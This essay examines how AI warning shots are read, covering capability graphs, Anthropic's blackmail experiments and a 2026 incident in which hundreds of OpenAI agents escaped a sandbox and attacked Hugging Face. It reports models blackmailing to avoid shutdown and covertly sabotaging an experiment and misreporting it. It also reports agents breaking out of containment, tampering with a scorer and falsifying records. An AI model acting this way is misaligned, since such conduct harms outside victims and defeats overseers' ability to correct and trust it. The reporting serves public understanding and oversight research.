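On 20 November 2026, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evidence about the abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR also warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are far longer than the originals and some call for judgement. Progress was still exponential on tasks where software could check the answer. But when models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff found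 none of the tests useful. The best models had still improved on this kind of task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

These results are more informative than another point on the old line, but they are harder to put in a headline because expert opinions of a test design can't easily be converted into hours.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of curve in November 2026. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. For N tokens, the loss is

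L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

Measuring loss does not require timing human workers or inventing harder tasks, and a model cannot easily reach the top of the scale. OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same withheld sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

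These numbers are hard to picture. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, a model that typically gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent would improve to about 51 per cent in a year at the old rate and 58 per cent at the new one. It is not obvious whether a gain of eight percentage points would mean tidier code or a machine that can do AI research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale.

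The curve also doesn't show much of the progress. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but the two models had similar losses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect much of the gain because it came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success.

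Conversely, loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. Researchers at METR suggest, as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could raise test scores even when loss barely changes.

The fall also doesn't necessarily mean that AI has started to accelerate its own development. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of ordinary human research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that the sample of code was small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This makes a pure measurement error at OpenAI less likely, but gw's explanation could still account for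 most of the difference.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to use loss to slow themselves down. Each would promise not to pass an agreed level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss. For example, companies might respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

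Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best such models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

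### Danger or progress

In the early 1970s, a graph of rising CFC sales would have looked like good news to DuPont's shareholders. After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, the same graph would have looked like a forecast of ozone loss, because people now had a theory that connected CFC sales with harm. METR's graph also needs a theory to connect it with harm, but experts still disagree about that theory.

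METR's researchers are most alarmed by the theory that AI agents able to do long programming tasks reliably could set off recursive self-improvement. But when the New York Times asked them how likely this runaway improvement was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1 per cent to around 10 per cent. They all knew the graph well, so it does not settle the question even for the people who make it.

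The line needs much less interpretation for investors, because longer tasks mean more work that AI companies can sell. A company with a high score can also advertise it, whereas companies never competed on the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. METR's graph may have sped up the progress that worries some of its readers by giving AI developers a target and their backers a reason to spend, though nobody has measured this effect.

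The best reason to read the graph as a warning is that METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited. If that is right, each rise in capability weakens the reassurance unless safeguards and alignment also improve, and the graph does not measure those.

On its own, the graph signals progress. Someone who already accepts a theory of AI danger can infer from it that there may be less time than they thought, but it gives everyone else little reason to accept the theory.

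| Feature | METR's time-horizon graph | OpenAI's pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Partly: the trend is firm, but single points are vague and long horizons unreliable | Yes within one company, but not comparable between companies |
| Visible | Yes: a rising line in hours of human work | Weakly: the line is clear but its units mean little to most people |
| Personal | Weakly: mainly through worries about jobs | No |
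| Attributable | Capability is traceable to a named model, but the graph records no harm | The same |
| Timely | Probably: it rises before any catastrophe, but nobody knows what level is dangerous | The same |
| Actionable | Weakly: no agreed response to a longer horizon | Partly: OpenAI has proposed shared limits, with known loopholes |

METR's graph does best on visibility, where the British ozone graphs did badly, but its effect depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling looks like an orderly straight line. On a linear scale, the early models lie almost flat along the bottom and the newest ones rise steeply. Both versions are accurate, so a presenter can choose whichever scale will reassure or frighten an audience.

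## Laboratory demonstrations of AI misbehaviour

METR's graph shows what AI models can do, but a demonstration can show one doing harm. Researchers build a situation in which a model could do something alarming, record what it does and publish the result. Some demonstrations test whether a model can do something dangerous, and others test whether it will. In the most famous one, Anthropic's Claude blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being shut down.

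### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic published the first version of the blackmail test in May 2025, in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. According to the report's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, researchers gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) noted that the model tried milder steps first.

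A month later, in *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Each model controlled the email system of a fictional firm, Summit Bridge, and found a plan to shut the model down and evidence of an executive's affair. All the models used blackmail in at least some runs. Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, and *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a defence of the study, reports that other leading models did so in roughly 80 per cent or more.

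Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone, and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. In remarks reproduced in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, he said that a conflict between the model's goals and its developers' could cause the behaviour by itself, as could a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy.

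In a more extreme scenario, the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models were willing to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and did not expect anyone to deploy current models in that way. The researchers also accepted that the blackmail scenario was unrealistic, because they had deliberately ruled out compromises. They were showing that the behaviour could occur and did not estimate how often it would. They wanted models that would refuse even when no compromise was available.

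### What newer models do

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company thinks the behaviour came mainly from pretraining text, and that its later safety training had failed to remove it. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

Showing a model examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice.

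A zero misbehaviour rate on a well-known test is weaker evidence of a model's good behaviour than it appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of evaluation awareness, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. In a small replication with 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario, the models refused, except in some answers that hit a length limit while apparently on the way to a refusal. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which describes the replication, concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

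Laboratory demonstrations of AI misbehaviour stop working over time because developers train against them and models may come to recognise them, whereas the ozone hole returned every spring regardless of how widely it was known.

Researchers have responded by looking for new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed each of 12 models in a simulated AI company and asked it to run an experiment it had earlier objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one case it disabled the key part of the experiment, reported success, and admitted this only when a colleague asked direct questions. Of the other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and only once. Several others often interfered but told the team.

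These figures are rough. With 20 runs, a result of 11 is compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent, and a result of zero with a rate of up to 16 per cent. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one against particular models, including Gemini, so they warn against using the results to rank companies. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test.

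The new result is arguably more worrying than the old one, since AI companies do use models to run experiments. But it is much harder to explain, because everyone knows what blackmail is, while secretly disabling part of a training run means little to most people.

### How the story travelled

A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the aim of the blackmail experiment was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). The British ozone researchers also thought about their audience when they compressed the time axis of their graph, but the hole they were showing existed independently of their research.

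Fortune covered the story within a day of the first report, in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025). By August, Edwards (2025) was complaining in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* that headlines read like science fiction and presented design flaws as deliberate deception.

The story reached the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2025. According to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, but stressed that this had been an experiment. He worried that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Clark added that nobody would know if Chinese models behaved the same way. Dunn replied that he was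 not sure he felt "a lot better".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, points out that Clark never explained why Dunn shouldn't worry. Dunn had made the kind of personal connection that people once made between hairspray and skin cancer. But the blackmail experiment had no remedy as obvious as the one for hairspray, so Clark could use it to support continued publication and closer study of Chinese models.

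At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a film clip to illustrate a rogue AI army. He said it was from *The Matrix*, though Mowshowitz says it came from something else. Fiction may even have helped cause the blackmail. Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training a model on the company's written principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reports that Elon Musk jokingly blamed Yudkowsky for the portrayals of evil AI, then accepted some of the blame himself.

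By 2026, some accounts of the experiments got details wrong. Rogelberg writes that Claude "blackmailed users", although its target was a fictional executive, and treats a study of 16 models as if they were all Claude. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, the business executive Betsy Atkins says every model entered systems without permission, but in the blackmail scenario the researchers had given the model access to the email system.

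Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, is more careful and makes clear that the company was simulated. But he leaves out that the researchers had closed off the model's other options. This is the most important omission because a model that chooses blackmail when it could argue its case is more alarming than one whose only alternative is failure.

### Is a staged scene evidence?

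David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, told Fox Business that the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. In his view, they had made blackmail the only logical result, so the model was following instructions rather than scheming. He called the study irresponsible and said that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory.

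Sacks is right that the researchers worked hard to get the result. But they had tuned the prompts on Claude, and the prompts also worked well on competitors' models, which would be unlikely if they only exploited a quirk of Claude. His claim about AI behaviour outside the lab is also weaker than it sounds. Lynch and colleagues describe a real AI agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. This was an attempt at coercion, although it involved no secret and no threat of shutdown.

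The usual reply to Sacks is that crash tests are staged too, and nobody dismisses the damage as showing only what the engineers wanted. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* similarly argues that a contrived test can establish that a behaviour exists and identify the conditions that bring it out, even if it reveals little about what the model normally does.

I think the analogy needs one addition, which is how often the conditions occur.

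Road accident records show how often cars hit things at a given speed, but nobody has similar records of the situations AI agents face. Suppose companies give agents a billion tasks a year, and one in ten million includes a damaging secret and a threat the agent can't easily escape. In those 100 situations, a model that blackmails 96 per cent of the time would do so 96 times a year, and one with a rate of 7 per cent would do so seven times. If the conditions never occur together, neither model would blackmail anyone.

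Another version of the objection is that the model was only playing a part. Its training data included many stories about machines that resist being shut down, and the emails set up a similar one. Anthropic's explanation partly supports this. But a person blackmailed by an agent with a real email account is no better off because the agent was imitating a story. The role-playing view matters more for predicting how future models will behave, since training on better stories might correct imitation more easily than a settled aim of self-preservation.

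### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

Critics also suspect that AI companies gain from frightening people, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. The suspicion was strongest in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to the model, along with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their software.

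Within weeks, officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and the White House considered rules for releasing new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The article says the response increased both the perceived threat and Anthropic's stature. Anthropic and OpenAI also briefed congressional staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Security professionals were calmer, and one person with early access to the model told Insurance Journal that AI had already been finding more flaws than people knew what to do with.

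Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well models exploit known flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

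The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they had started spending far more on looking for them. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

So the announcement was good publicity and also largely justified. A commercial motive is a reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't determine their results. The motive may still make the next warning less believable, especially when a company controls access to the evidence. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed such abilities could no longer be kept from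 malicious users. If they were right, the restricted release gave defenders only a few extra months.

### Agreeing on the demonstration first

Some people who worry about AI suggest asking sceptics in advance which demonstration would change their minds. Researchers could then try to produce it, and officials might commit to act if the demonstration succeeded. This would answer Branwen's complaint that people decide only afterwards what counts as a warning shot.

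It is hard to find a demonstration that is both convincing and early enough. One researcher's example was an AI taking control of a data centre, which might come too late. A study involving the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and looked for the findings that would most change their views. The most influential would be an evaluation group discovering that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

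That is a big change in relative terms. The odds against catastrophe shorten from 999:1 to 99:1, so the sceptics would be treating the finding as about ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Someone who starts at 20 per cent and gives the finding the same weight would end up at about 70 per cent. Because the two could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to halt AI development, an agreement on what to do would be more useful than a shared belief about the risk.

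It would also have to cover how researchers run the demonstration. If they can revise a scenario hundreds of times, a successful demonstration will face Sacks's objection again. Both sides could agree beforehand on who writes the scenario, how many attempts are allowed and what harmless options the model has. They would also need to agree on what they would conclude from a failure, because sceptics have little reason to take part in a test that can only increase concern.

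### Effects and scores

Nobody seems to have published a study measuring whether the blackmail experiment changed the views of lawmakers or the public. Dunn's reaction is one anecdote. The meetings after the Mythos announcement are better evidence that a demonstration can get governments' attention, but officials were responding to real flaws in software their banks used, as well as to Anthropic's description of them.

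| Feature | Blackmail experiment | Mythos Preview announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Partly: others can rerun it, but a famous scenario soon stops being a good test | Partly: a clear jump in exploiting flaws, an uncertain one in finding them |
| Visible | Yes: anyone can retell the story | Partly: the claim is simple but the flaws are technical |
| Personal | Yes: people imagine their own secrets or bank details | Indirectly: through banks and everyday software |
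| Attributable | Disputed: critics blame the prompt | Mostly: outside tests confirm much of the ability, though other models share some of it |
| Timely | Yes: it came before any comparable harm | Yes, but perhaps by only a few months |
| Actionable | Partly: developers can retrain models, but it suggests no particular law | Yes for defenders, who can repair the flaws |

The ozone hole stayed visible while governments negotiated because companies could not restore the ozone layer by adjusting one product. Anthropic, by contrast, could retrain Claude, and within a year it had removed the blackmail behaviour that had alarmed Congress. Anthropic says its methods still cannot rule out catastrophic action by Claude, but that warning is much less memorable than the blackmail was.

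## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The break-in is the closest thing so far to a test of what a warning shot achieves, because it had a real victim and wasn't scripted. Critics could dismiss the blackmail experiment because its victim was fictional and researchers had used hundreds of prompts to get the result.

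### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had weaker safeguards than its public products, and most of the trouble came from an internal research model OpenAI did not intend to release.

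The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and began searching other companies' systems for help. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Starting on 11 July, AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

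### METR's findings

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's own report did not give the number of agents that joined the attack, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

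The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test, though not in the obvious way.

1. They soon worked out what data to submit without completing the tasks.
2. From the research paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, and would fail them for cheating.
3. They looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and divided this work among dozens or even hundreds of agents.
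4. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the data they already had.

The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. When one paused over this, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise that month, Claude Mythos 5 had often reasoned that its real targets were part of the test, an excuse that is weaker for the agents in this attack.

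METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which ended on 13 July and left out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some decisions about wording and redaction. Those decisions probably did not affect the main figures, but they might have affected the report's tone.

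### Whether it was a warning shot

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

The event closely fits Carlsmith's 2022 definition of a warning shot, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, gained unauthorized access and tried to tamper with their own scoring. Because that definition predates the event, Branwen's complaint that people decide only afterwards what counts as a warning shot applies less here.

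Similar behaviour had attracted much less attention before. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that Claude Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox and posted on public web pages without being instructed to, and that such developments drew little or no reaction from the media or policymakers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hugging Face break-in was different because an outside victim reported an attack before anyone knew who was behind it. This gave journalists a crime story and a source other than OpenAI.

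### Bills, a hearing and lawsuits

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

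The bill came quickly because its sponsors had already written it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything in public. The break-in gave the sponsors an example to support the bill, much as the ozone hole appeared when governments were already working on a treaty.

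The break-in did not match the bill's terms very well either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill, which was still in committee in late November.

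Other AI bills were also moving slowly. By 17 September, 11 had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. By the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, had signed a plan with internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The first deadlines include hiring outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is unclear how much the break-in contributed to the agreement.

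On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that LASST wants no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI accepted that the incident was serious but called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

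Senators discussed the break-in the next day, at a subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". The chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that existing law makes this difficult because criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, and no human had intended the attack. He asked Congress to consider strict liability, which does not depend on intent or carelessness, for cases where AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

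Nobody at the hearing seems to have disputed that the incident was serious, but the senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government which restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents run out of control. The ozone negotiators had also worried about foreign competitors, but they could settle the matter in a treaty that bound both sides.

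California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company is a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it is also an argument for rules that cover every company.

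By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | How it bears on the break-in |
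|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations would check models |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | The model mainly responsible was never meant for release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies | Covers internal use, and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |

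Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act fits the break-in best. It is the only one with a Republican backer, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. It is too early to say that the break-in failed as a warning to Congress. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the first report of the ozone hole, and these proposals appeared within five months of the break-in, though AI is changing much faster than the ozone layer did.

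### More AI as the remedy

Some of the first responses were calls for wider use of AI. When OpenAI admitted responsibility, it argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Willison thought the incident was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models was hurting efforts to secure software. An industry letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

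This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted, although their example was a biological weapon. The argument has some merit, because defenders do need to find flaws before attackers do. It is also convenient for both companies, because OpenAI sells such models and Hugging Face hosts open ones. But even if better defences had kept the agents out of Hugging Face, OpenAI would still have had hundreds of agents trying to break in somewhere.

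### The story in front of an audience

Engagious, a message-testing firm, tried out arguments about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. The firm says this had a sizeable persuasive effect, and the full message now worked with both groups. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

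The result is plausible, because the break-in actually happened, whereas listeners have to take an executive's warning on trust from someone who is still building the product. But the tests are weak evidence of how much difference the story made, because focus groups are small and Engagious gives no group sizes or scores. Engagious also changed the script in other ways between rounds. It added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive. Engagious also tests messages for a living, so it has a reason to report that it has found one that works.

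A better test would give half of a large group the script with the story and the other half the same script without it. It would also include a good reply to the script. The opposing script that Engagious tested promised miracles in health, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe much of it. An informed critic would have said that OpenAI had turned down its safeguards and missed earlier warnings, but nobody told participants this.

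In the first round, participants already supported all six policies Engagious described, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch. The story seems to have made catastrophic risk more believable, but participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. National polls from that autumn are a better guide to how widely the public shares these views.

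Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, which may matter more than how they reacted to it. By the second round, two members of Congress had cited it when they announced their bill, and security experts had argued about it for weeks. If these participants were typical, the break-in was not yet a salient signal.

### Klonick's argument against the "rogue AI" story

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks officials learned the wrong lesson. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, Klonick (2026) accepts that the attack was real and that OpenAI did not stage it, but she objects to how the company described it. In her view, OpenAI's apology was also an advertisement, because it described the escape of models so capable and determined that a sandbox could not hold them. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that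 repeats an industry's grandest claims about its own power.

In her view, OpenAI had weakened its safeguards, built its sandbox badly and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. A kill switch addresses the danger of an overpowerful machine, but not these failures. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to others. She also warns that a bad rule is hard to replace once companies have adapted to it, citing website cookie notices as an example.

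Several findings published after Klonick wrote on 29 July support her. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what it meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening.

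The timing is especially awkward for supporters of a kill switch. OpenAI was able to stop its test runs, but it didn't begin doing so until 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, because nobody was watching closely enough to see a reason to stop them sooner.

Klonick writes that the models escaped because someone left the door open. The best reply is that bad security explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next. METR's report, which came out four weeks after her article, describes about 700 agents cooperating in an attack on an outside company, although agents recognised that it was outside their tasks, and other agents falsifying records of their own actions. A company that fixes only its security still has a system that will try to exploit the next weakness, and future systems may be better at it.

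Klonick's commercial explanation also covers only some of the cases. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures within weeks of OpenAI's, according to LawAI (2026). The institute is a government body, so it has no shares to sell. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) accepts that OpenAI turned a security failure into publicity, but argues that the implications are real and go well beyond one company.

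Klonick's policies are still mostly sound, because audits and incident reports would be useful whether the main fault lay with the models or with OpenAI. She feared that the "rogue AI" story would push Congress towards the wrong remedy, and this has only partly happened. The first bill, for a kill switch, might not have covered the incident. But by December the SAFE AI Act included liability to third parties and checks on internal use, and the other two proposals relied on independent verification. Some people who fear a loss of control and some who mainly distrust the companies can therefore support the same rules, though they would disagree about whether those rules are enough.

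### How the break-in scores

Advocates of a halt proposed eight criteria for a warning shot. Four of them have no counterpart among the six features, so the table lists those four separately at the end.

| Feature or criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Measurable | Weakly: investigators counted agents and messages, but nobody can repeat the event as a regular measurement |
| Visible | Partly: the story is easy to tell, but most of Engagious's participants had never heard it |
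| Personal | Weakly: the victim was a company that few people use |
| Attributable | Mostly: OpenAI admitted that its models did it, but critics dispute how much to blame the models and how much the company |
| Timely | Yes: it came before any catastrophe, though nobody knows by how long |
| Actionable | Partly: audits and better containment are available, but a reliable cure for misalignment is not |
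| Likely | Yes: it happened, and other organisations reported similar failures |
| Sudden | Partly: the attack took days, but the public learned its full scale six weeks later |
| Unexpected | Yes for most people, less so for researchers who had warned of it |
| Producing backlash | Partly: it led to lawsuits and stricter bills, and also to calls for more AI in defence |

The low scores for visibility and personal relevance may rise. The *Nature* paper on the ozone hole also attracted little notice until NASA's coloured maps appeared in newspapers about six months later. So far, the only images of the break-in are METR's charts of messages per hour, which are more like the graphs in the *Nature* paper than NASA's maps.

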